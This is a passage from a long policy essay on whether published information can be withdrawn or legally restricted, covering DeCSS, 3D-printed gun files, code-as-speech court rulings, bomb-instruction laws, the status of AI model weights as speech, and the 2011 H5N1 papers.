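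Inman's recollections partly support this. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users took up encryption much more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to intelligence was smaller. But he attributed this to a lack of demand, saying that many high-grade systems had been available but had not sold. If customers did not want encryption in the 1980s, the export rules did little to limit its use then. Hellman added that people who do use strong tools often make mistakes that let an agency read their messages anyway.

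The strongest argument that the rules worked therefore rests on the period from about 1992 to 2000, when browsers and office programs brought encryption to millions of people who had never asked for it. The 40-bit limit probably kept a lot of traffic readable in those years. But the rules can't explain all of the later delay in encrypting the web. In January 2017, 17 years after the liberalisation, websites still encrypted only about half of the pages that Firefox users loaded, largely because certificates cost money and setting up encryption took effort.

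The intelligence gained in that period is still mostly secret, so nobody outside the agencies can compare it with the harm to businesses and private users. Inman has changed his mind about how to weigh the two. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter designs as an example of the damage that poor security outside government can do. He said that if he faced the same decision again, he would worry less about protecting the NSA's ability to collect intelligence and would want to know how quickly the researchers could put good encryption into use.

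## Can a file be withdrawn once it is online?

PGP had reached foreign computers before American prosecutors decided what to do about its author, and the prosecutors never tried to get the copies back. Film studios tried in 1999 to get a DVD-unlocking program off the internet, and the State Department tried in 2013 to do the same with the plans for a plastic pistol. Neither file disappeared, but the studios lost much less than that suggests.

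### A program that unlocked DVDs

Studios began selling films on DVD in 1997, once they could encrypt the discs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Only a player with a secret "player key" can show an encrypted film. According to *US Second Circuit Court of Appeals Decision* (2001), manufacturers paid a fee for the keys and promised to keep them confidential. Their players showed films but did not let viewers copy them. The keys were 40 bits long, the length that US export rules then favoured, but if a manufacturer hid its key badly, people could find it without guessing.

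In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software DVD player. They used what they extracted to write DeCSS, a Windows program that unscrambled a DVD and saved the film to a hard drive. The court record suggests that Johansen wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player.

Hundreds of websites posted DeCSS within a few months. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, and some sites refused. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, who had put the program online with an article about it. That August a federal judge ordered him to stop posting DeCSS and knowingly linking to other copies. The appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

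By then programmers had made a game of getting around the ban. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions of the code in an online gallery. Seth Schoen, an American programmer, wrote one as a haiku of 465 stanzas. Others competed to write the shortest version. According to Tech Insider's *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery*, the record in March 2001 was 434 bytes, small enough to fit on a business card. A programmer in Finland hid the code in the digits of a very long prime number, and PrimePages' *illegal prime* discusses whether a number could be against the law.

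The film industry seemed unsure which copies of the code to pursue. In August 2000 a company that sold the code on T-shirts became a defendant in a DeCSS suit, as Slashdot's *If You Can Put It On A T-Shirt, It's Speech* reported. The following year a representative of the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, told a reporter that a T-shirt didn't concern the MPAA because a shirt can't decrypt a film.

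The legal pressure probably removed some copies. Searches on AltaVista, then a popular search engine, found 28 English-language sites offering DeCSS in January 2001 and 23 in March 2003. Seven sites offered it throughout that period. A separate search of sites in the European Union and China found 87. These searches missed obscure pages, so the true numbers were higher. People who wanted to copy DVDs had better programs by 2003, and many of the remaining sites seem to have kept DeCSS as a protest.

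The body that licensed CSS had also sued in California in 1999, arguing that DeCSS revealed a trade secret. An appeals court there found in 2004 that so many people had republished the code that it had probably stopped being secret by the time the licensing body asked for an injunction (summarised in *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful*). On that finding, the secret probably lasted only a few months after the leak.

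Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under a law against breaking into data. They wanted a 90-day suspended sentence, a fine of $2,940 and his computer equipment, according to CBS News' *DVD Hacker Hero Acquitted Again*. A court acquitted him in January 2003. *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) records that the appeal court also acquitted him on 22 December. The appeal judge said Johansen was free to copy DVDs he had bought. The prosecutors gave up the case two weeks later.

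### What the studios kept

After the leak, companies still needed a licence to sell DVD players, and the licence forbade them to let customers copy films, so most people's players were unaffected.

The industry could also sue firms that sold copying tools, because a firm can be found and made to pay damages. 321 Studios, an American company that sold software for copying DVDs, went to court in 2002 to have the software declared legal. The company lost in 2004 and closed the same year. An anonymous British programmer gave away a similar tool called DVD Decrypter, and stopped work on it in 2005 after a legal threat. Other people kept the last version online. The threat still helped the industry, because a program that is no longer updated works on fewer new discs as studios change their copy protection.

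DVD sales kept growing for several years after 1999. Nobody knows how many more people would have copied films if the studios had done nothing, so we can't credit the lawsuits with all of that growth. Most customers probably found it easier to buy or rent a disc than to copy one.

For HD DVD, a later format, the industry adopted a stronger system with 128-bit keys and a way to revoke keys that leaked. Early in 2007 hobbyists found a key that unlocked the discs then on sale. That April the MPAA and the system's licensing body began sending letters demanding that websites remove the key and any links to it. The key was harder to remove than DeCSS because it was a single 16-byte number that anyone could write on a piece of paper. On 1 May John Marcotte, an artist, published a striped flag whose colours encoded the number. The same day users of Digg, a news-sharing site, reposted the key faster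 than the staff could delete it, and the company stopped trying.

The licensing body changed the key for new discs, but hobbyists extracted the replacement within weeks. The change could not protect discs already sold, because the old key would always open them.

### The Liberator

A 3D printer builds an object in layers, usually of plastic, from a digital design. In December 2012 MakerBot, a printer company, removed designs for gun parts from Thingiverse, its public design library. In response, activists set up DEFCAD, a library devoted to guns, to host the removed designs. One of them was Cody Wilson, a Texas law student who had recently founded a group called Defense Distributed.

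Defense Distributed released the plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic, on 6 May 2013. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down, because publishing them online might count as exporting technical data under the arms regulations. The group complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

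The department's letter bound only Defense Distributed, which sued in 2015. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the group publish. Defense Distributed put the files back up in late July, and within days a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. The dispute covered only the group's own website, and by then the Liberator had been available elsewhere for five years.

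Meanwhile the designs were improving. In February 2019 a group of designers formed Deterrence Dispensed, an online collective with no central publisher. By 2020 it claimed thousands of members, many of them in places where making a gun without a licence is a crime. Its best-known design is a semi-automatic carbine that needs no regulated gun parts. In 2013 officials could write to Wilson, but a collective can carry on after losing any one member or website. Its members can also ask one another what went wrong with a print, which gives them some of the practical help that Libya's centrifuge engineers lacked.

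### How many printed guns do police find?

The longest-running count comes from Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. In the 20 American cities where it found five years of data, police recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, WUFT (2025) reported. Everytown notes that total recoveries of crime guns were falling at the time.

The tenfold rise starts from a very small number. The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) reports that the figures come from about two dozen police departments, while the country's nearly 18,000 departments together seize tens of thousands of guns a year. The count covers only cities that kept records, and these may not be typical. Officers have also had more reason to look for printed parts since 2020, so some of the rise may come from better recognition.

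National figures cover many more guns but do not show how many were printed. American police sent about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). These "ghost guns" have no serial numbers. Many came from kits of nearly finished parts, and the federal report did not count those separately from printed guns.

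By contrast, more recent state figures show declines. In California, recoveries of ghost guns linked to crime fell by 17 per cent in 2025 and were 37 per cent below their 2021 level, according to the governor's office in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Massachusetts agencies reported 196 ghost guns in 2025, down from 205 the year before. Printed guns could still be increasing within these totals if guns made from kits are declining faster, and data from Everytown's cities suggest that this happened up to 2024.

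The best-known crime linked to a printed gun is the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. Police say the killer probably used a printed gun, and reporters have linked its design to Deterrence Dispensed.

### Why copies survive and most people never use them

Officials can withdraw a file completely only if every host cooperates. Suppose that 100 websites carry a file and each has a 95 per cent chance of removing it when asked. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them remove it is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. Even if each site's chance is 99 per cent, the chance that all of them remove it is only 37 per cent. The real odds are worse, because people who post a file in protest are the least likely to take it down, and anyone with a private copy can post it again.

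A demand for removal can also draw attention to the file. This is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house drew a huge audience to the picture. Few people would have put a DVD program on a T-shirt or an HD DVD key on a flag if nobody had tried to ban them. But most demands for removal probably draw no protest.

A file that anyone can find may still have few users. Someone who wanted to copy a film in 1999 had to hear about DeCSS, find a working copy and have a lot of disk space. Making a gun takes more effort, because it requires a printer, some skill and usually metal parts. People downloaded the Liberator more than 100,000 times in two days, but seven years later police in 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns of any design in a year. The comparison is rough, because the downloaders lived all over the world and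 police find only some of the guns. Still, most people who downloaded the file in 2013 probably never made a working weapon. The State Department's letter had little to do with that, since the first design was poor and printing it was a lot of trouble for a single shot.

The same friction is less useful against 3D-printed guns than against copied films. A studio makes money as long as most customers pay, so it can tolerate a few thousand skilled copiers. A government trying to prevent murders has to worry about the few people willing to take the trouble. Friction also declines as designs improve and printers get cheaper. The Association of 3D Printing estimates that the number of printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some now cost only a few hundred dollars.

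### From files to printers, parts and sellers

American lawmakers are still trying to restrict files. A bulletin from the California Department of Justice (2025) describes new grounds for suing people who distribute gun-making code to anyone without a licence. But much of the recent effort goes into restricting things that are harder to copy.

In 2022 the ATF, the federal firearms agency, began requiring background checks for people buying kits that they could easily turn into a gun. Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas struck down the rule in August 2026, partly because Americans had long made their own guns without regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*.

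Lawmakers have more recently begun to target 3D printers. In May 2026 New York passed the first law that could require them to refuse to print guns. Experts will set a standard for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and rejects any that look similar. The requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the experts decide the technology isn't ready.

California followed on 26 September, when Governor Newsom signed AB 2047 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). Under the definitions in the California Legislature's *AB 2047*, a printer with blocking technology must not start any job until an algorithm has checked the file. Udinmwen's *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026) reports that the main duty can't take effect until ASTM, a private standards body, has acted,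 and that existing machines are exempt from it.

A supplier of shape-matching software told the Associated Press that the technology was mature enough for the job. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but said "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. Stricter software would also block more harmless objects, because it checks only shape, and a bracket or a tube can resemble a gun part.

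California's approach also shares part of the problem with files, because the exempt printers will work for years and owners may be able to replace the software on new ones. The bill's drafters tried to deter software replacement by making it a crime to disable the blocking. According to a California Senate analysis of an earlier version, that crime applies only to people who intend to make guns. EFF objected that the ban would in effect criminalise open-source alternatives to the manufacturer's software, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. Even so, a printer is easier to control than a file, because a manufacturer has to build and sell each printer.

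Sellers of raw material may be the next targets. On 5 October 2026 San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes the plastic filament used in 3D printers. The county accuses the company of sponsoring gun-printing influencers and giving technical advice on using its products for firearms. It does not seek to ban filament, according to the complaint quoted by Edwards (2026) in *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*. Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights site, objects that the county is suing over what a company said about a legal product.

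## When can the law forbid publishing code or instructions?

San Diego County's complaint against Polymaker is partly about advice, which American law normally treats as speech. Computer files are harder to classify because a programmer can read a program to learn how it works, but a computer can also run it without anyone reading it. American judges have disagreed since the 1990s about how much free-speech protection such files deserve. In the most recent appeals ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit rejected the popular idea that all code is speech.

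The Third Circuit is a regional federal court of appeals. Its rulings bind only the lower federal courts in its own group of states, so the law can differ between regions until the Supreme Court settles the question.

### The encryption cases

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed source code for several encryption methods. The department said he could, because the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department ruled that the disk was a munition, and Karn sued.

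Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's case in March 1996. He assumed that the code was speech, but thought the rule was content-neutral because officials objected to how easily a foreigner could use the disk, not to any idea it expressed. He also held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the Munitions List. Treating the disk differently from the book made some practical sense, because printed code is harder to use, as the volunteers who scanned PGP later found. But Schneier's listings were much shorter than PGP's, and a patient typist could have copied them. The case ended without a final ruling on appeal after the government relaxed its rules, and a trial judge's decision binds no other court.

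Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or his paper about it. The trial judge held that both were speech and compared source code to mathematical and musical notation. She even thought that object code, the ones and zeros a machine runs, was a protected language (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

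In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also ruled for Bernstein, by two to one, on narrower grounds. It found that cryptographers use source code to state their hypotheses precisely and to check one another's work, so code used this way was expressive. It gave no opinion on object code. The panel struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. Judge Nelson, who dissented, called encryption source code a building tool. He accepted that academics could share it to show what they had built, but said its ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

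The Ninth Circuit soon withdrew the panel's ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did. Rozenshtein writes that the government settled and let Bernstein post his work, while the Third Circuit says the rehearing became moot. Either way, the most famous ruling for the slogan "code is speech" has no legal force. Rozenshtein thinks the slogan also exaggerates the ruling, which held only that a text can be speech even though it is code.

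Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means" for programmers to share what they know about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. A program's practical effects would matter only at the next stage, when a court decided under intermediate scrutiny whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict the code. The judges sent the case back for that decision, but by then the government had mostly dropped the restrictions. *Junger* is still binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

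Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected that everything is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about itself. For example, the best way to explain a new padlock is to let someone take it apart, and robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery. If teaching value were enough, the First Amendment would cover nearly all conduct. This objection seems right about the Sixth Circuit's wording but less so about its result, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody robs banks mainly to teach.

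### DeCSS and the gun files

In the DeCSS case of 2001, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that programmers are speaking in the constitutional sense when they show code to other programmers, but not when they give commands to a computer. The court counted object code as speech too, because some people can read it. Eric Corley still lost because the copyright law he had broken was aimed at the program's ability to unlock a DVD, regardless of what a reader might learn from it, and the court found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. A person has to click on DeCSS before it does anything, but the judges thought that such a brief act did not make the program's function any more like speech.

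A court can accept that code is speech and still order its publisher to take it down. For anyone planning to release a program, the reason for a restriction may matter more than whether the code counts as speech.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, avoided the question in 2016. Defense Distributed had sued the State Department over its gun files and wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order allowing it to publish while the case continued. Two of the three judges refused, reasoning that a mistaken refusal would cause the company some delay, while files published by mistake would stay online for good even if the government later won. Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought the files were speech, that the government had imposed a prior restraint, and that her colleagues should have addressed the constitutional question.

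The majority's argument resembles Judge Warren's against *The Progressive*, but it had a stronger factual basis because people do keep copies of gun files. The majority gave less weight to the fact that other websites already had copies, so one more would have added little. The decision concerned only temporary relief, and the 2018 settlement ended the case before any court ruled on whether the files were protected.

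### New Jersey's gun-file law

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing files for making guns to the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey except a licensed gun manufacturer digital instructions "that may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part. The company resumed publishing online in 2020, but it screens its customers and turns away people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

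The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law. For several years the courts mainly argued about whether Texas or New Jersey judges should hear the case. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal of the case.

Judge Krause accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but put the burden on the publisher to show that it does. Under her opinion, purely functional code, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, gets no protection. She adopted Kerr's bank robbery example and rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music, because a musical score has no purely functional use. She instead compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, although they have protected a book about mushrooms as expression.

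Under the new test, a court has to look at five things:

- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- the purpose for which the code operates
- what the code communicates, if anything

The court never applied the test to a gun file, because the complaint had too little detail. Defense Distributed had listed file formats without explaining which ones a printer could use. The company mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, which could have meant printing instructions or a history of the pistol. It also said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but the court treated that as a bare assertion. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add details.

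The company also argued that the words "may be used" were too vague, since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The court disagreed because the law covers only digital models capable of programming a printer, and so does not cover a text file about federal gun law.

Both sides have exaggerated the result. The court did not decide whether New Jersey could justify its law if the files turned out to be speech, so Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026) goes too far in treating the ruling as a defeat for the claim that people have a right to download guns. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) describes the dismissal as largely a matter of technicalities. That is fair about the complaint, but the five-part test is a new substantive rule, and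 judges elsewhere have started to use it. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida called it persuasive and refused temporary relief in another case, *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, because the pleadings did not contain enough facts.

Nobody knows how much weight each of the test's five factors carries, and a publisher who guesses wrong in New Jersey risks prison. A publisher with a more detailed complaint might still win. Deterrence Dispensed, whose members study and revise one another's designs, could probably show more exchange of ideas than Defense Distributed tried to.

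The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April, and in August the losing side asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when courts should consider the code's function. The Sixth Circuit considers it when weighing the government's reasons, while the Third considers it earlier, when deciding whether the Constitution applies. The petition also cites *Green v. Department of Justice*, a 2022 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said that every circuit to consider the matter had treated code as speech. The government had conceded the point in that case, so the remark is weaker support than it looks.

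New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The Court asked for a response anyway on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and by early December the Court had not said whether it would take the case. It could also hear only the petition's other question, about which state's courts should have kept the lawsuit.

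### Instructions in plain language

New Jersey's law does not restrict a written gun-making manual unless it takes the form of a digital model. No one disputes that instructions in ordinary language are speech, so courts look at what the author intended, how specific the help was and who received it.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of revenge at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if he intends to produce immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. A manual almost never meets this test, because its readers may open it months later, with no one urging them on.

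In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him to inherit the boy's legal settlement. Perry had bought a manual for contract killers from Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher in Colorado, and had followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for helping him.

The trial judge applied *Brandenburg* and dismissed the suit, but in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) the Fourth Circuit reinstated it. It held that *Brandenburg* protects people who argue for crime in the abstract, whereas the families accused Paladin of aiding and abetting a particular kind of crime. The law has long punished people who use words to help commit crimes, such as an accomplice who explains how to open a safe.

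Paladin had made this unusually easy by conceding that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped Perry. It did so to get a quick ruling on the constitutional question. The court thought a jury could also have inferred the intention from the book's text and marketing. But it said that a publisher would not normally be liable just because it could foresee, as novelists, chemists and news reporters all can, that somebody might misuse its information.

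Paladin settled with the families in 1999 and withdrew the manual, after selling about 13,000 copies. The text is still online.

Congress used a similar idea in a law on bomb-making the same year. The Justice Department had reported in 1997 that bomb-making instructions were easy to find in libraries and on the internet, and had recommended a ban limited by the speaker's state of mind. The statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information on how to do so, with the intent that somebody will use it in a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give such information to a particular person knowing that they plan such a crime. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison.

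Reported prosecutions are few, and because most defendants pleaded guilty, appeals courts have had little chance to say where the limits are. Three cases show the range:

- Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in Los Angeles, hosted a guide that somebody else had written. He pleaded guilty and received a year in prison in 2003.
- Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist with a conviction for arson, answered a question about his methods after a public talk in San Diego in 2003. A jury could not agree on whether he had intended anyone to copy him. He later pleaded guilty and received a year and a day.
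- Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas, discussed possible attacks with an undercover FBI agent in 2019 and sent him instructions. He received two and a half years.

Smith's case was the easiest to prove because his only listener had told him what the instructions were for. Coronado spoke to a roomful of people, and prosecutors had to infer his intentions from his speech.

### Britain's possession offence

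British law is much broader. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to a person preparing or committing an act of terrorism. In 2019, Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant had a terrorist purpose.

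The courts have narrowed the offence somewhat. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the information must by its nature give practical help to a terrorist, so a train timetable is not enough even though a bomber might use one. A defendant can also plead a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. In the same case, the Lords rejected the excuse of a mentally ill prisoner who said he had collected the material to annoy his guards.

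Americans can legally buy *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 American book that includes bomb recipes, but Britain has prosecuted people for having it. Police charged Josh Walker, a student who had fought against Islamic State in Syria, after finding part of the book in his room. He said he had printed it for a role-playing game, and a jury acquitted him in 2017. In 2021 another jury convicted Ben John, a student with a large collection of far-right material, for having a copy. The judge suspended his sentence, but the Court of Appeal sent him to prison for two years.

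| Rule | State of mind | Kind of information | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg* | Intends lawless action at once | Advocacy, with or without instructions | People likely to act on it |
| *Rice v. Paladin* | Intends to help criminals | Detailed practical steps | Can be the general public |
| 842(p), intent | Intends its use in a violent federal crime | How to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Anyone |
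| 842(p), knowledge | Knows that the recipient plans such a crime | The same | That recipient |
| Section 58 | Knows what kind of material it is | Practical help to a terrorist | None needed |

Suppose a student keeps a bomb manual out of curiosity. She commits no crime under the American rules in the table, but in Britain she may have to persuade a jury that her excuse is reasonable. If she sends the manual to a friend who has told her he is planning an attack, she breaks the American statute too, even if she hopes he won't go through with it.

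Section 58 lets the police act before anyone has been hurt and without proving a plan. But it also puts curious or foolish people at risk of prosecution, and they can't be sure in advance what a jury will excuse. An American court would almost certainly strike down a similar law. The instructions are still easy to find in both countries.

### Controls on ingredients

Governments can also restrict the materials needed to make bombs. Since 2015 members of the British public have needed a licence to buy or possess certain chemicals above set concentrations, and sellers have had to report suspicious transactions. The European Union has had similar rules since 2014 and tightened them in 2021. The United States has been slower. In 2007 Congress ordered controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that Timothy McVeigh used to kill 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. The Department of Homeland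 Security proposed a rule in 2011 and had still not finished it a decade later.

Controls on materials avoid most of the problems of restricting speech. An official can refuse to license a chemical without asking what the buyer believes or has read. A seller may also become suspicious of a buyer. In 2011 an American supply company told the FBI about an odd order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who had bomb-making instructions but needed a supplier for the chemicals. Agents found that he had been planning a bombing, and he is now serving a life sentence.

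Other buyers have passed as legitimate customers. Anders Breivik registered a farming business in Norway to buy fertiliser, which he used in a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo. Most of the chemicals have ordinary uses, so a licensing system has to approve many buyers. Some attackers also switch to unlisted substances.

### Are model weights speech?

A developer who releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, usually also publishes a paper and some source code. The paper is plainly speech, and *Junger* supports treating the source code as speech too, but it is disputed whether the weights are speech.

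Digital rights groups rely on the encryption cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the Commerce Department that the government might have to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. A joint letter led by CDT and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned that export controls on model weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". EFF argues that people need access to AI tools to express themselves, so limits on models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption. An essay in Lawfare, an online law and security journal, goes further and describes language models as "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. The essay admits that this description is contestable, but if it is right, restrictions on models would face strict scrutiny.

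TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that model outputs are protected because people have a right to receive information and companies have a right to editorial control.

Rozenshtein thinks that weights fall comfortably outside the protection for code. Anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow a small model's source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading its weights, which people use to make a machine run. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about the California bill SB 1047, adds that nobody writes the weights, since a training process produces them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against giving weights this protection.

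*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) extends the argument to what models produce. It argues that a model's output is not speech because a model has no intentions, so users can't claim a right to receive it as speech. This probably goes too far. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on readers' own rights when it protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The *Lawfare* article on SB 1047 is more cautious and accepts that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

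Most of the five points in the Third Circuit's test would probably count against protecting model weights. Weights resemble object code more than source code, and most people who download them want to run the model. But researchers also exchange weights to examine and alter them, and the Second Circuit protected object code when one programmer showed it to another. A researcher in New York (Second Circuit) might therefore have a better claim than one in New Jersey (Third Circuit) with the same file.

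Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. A developer might release weights to protest regulation, so that the release itself would carry a message. A ban might also stop people from using models at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would stop people from playing it. He discounted the second exception in 2024 because most people used models on a company's servers and didn't need the weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity, which weakens his argument.

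Even if model weights are partly speech, a safety law restricting them might survive a First Amendment challenge. The *Lawfare* article on SB 1047 argues that such a law restricts weights because of what they can do, just as copyright law restricted DeCSS, and that intermediate scrutiny would apply. It compares the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

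This argument is convincing for a model that can break into computers by itself, but less so for one that explains to a user how to make a weapon, because that harm depends on what the user reads. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a ban on training terrorist groups. The government said the ban was aimed at conduct, but the Court applied a more demanding test because whether the law applied depended on what the speakers wanted to teach. It still upheld the ban. A narrow rule about mass-casualty weapons might pass the same test, but a rule against models that explain "dangerous" subjects in general probably would not.

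The laws on instructions give regulators little basis for restricting the release of model weights. A developer who releases weights to the public normally doesn't intend to assist a crime and doesn't know which of the people downloading them is planning one, so neither *Rice v. Paladin* nor 842(p) would usually apply. However, a person who used a model to coach a known attacker would be as guilty as one who used a book.

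### Safeguards for a licensing law

Vagle argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because several faults the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules would be faults in any licensing system. Applicants need to know the criteria, get an answer by a fixed date and be able to challenge a refusal in court. A law that included these protections from the start would also be less vulnerable if the Supreme Court sided with Defense Distributed. Such protections may be needed, since Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's decisions have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

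The American government's current system would have trouble meeting even the requirement of clear criteria. In October 2026 the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing AI models. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. A developer can't easily show that officials have misapplied a standard it has never seen.

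Deadlines are harder to get right because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time. The Fifth Circuit's point about gun files also applies to model weights, since a developer can release them later but can't take them back. The procedural tests for film licences allow a compromise, which is a brief hold while a judge decides.

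## What happened when a biosecurity board asked journals to withhold the H5N1 papers?

In December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu. Because this was a request, not an order, it avoided the legal problems of a prior restraint. By the following June both journals had published the papers in full, and the government had started to regulate risky experiments as well as the papers about them.

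### What alarmed people

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that occasionally infects people. By 2011 about 60 per cent of patients with confirmed infections had died, although mild cases probably went uncounted. Nearly all the confirmed patients had caught the virus from birds, and it did not spread easily between people.

Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers study flu in ferrets because the animals catch it and pass it on much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. In 2006 it had convened a panel that called for experiments on how bird flu might evolve, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* recounts.

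Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Some people feared that the virus would escape from a laboratory, and others feared that a terrorist or hostile government would use his paper to make it.

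### A request without a way to share

The manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff, who passed their concerns to the health department. The department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014) describes hundreds of hours of closed discussion. On 20 December the board recommended that the authors publish their general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments.

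*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research, but American physicists had withheld papers on fission in 1940. The request was new for the board, however, which had recommended full publication of research on the 1918 "Spanish flu" virus some years earlier. The board's chair, Paul Keim, later wished that the members had taken more time over that decision.

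The board wanted health officials and scientists with a legitimate need to see the missing details, but nobody had a system for giving them access. John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a way to send such information to a limited group of vetted users. He told the board this, but nothing came of it. Keim said that working out how to distribute the details was "not our job", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

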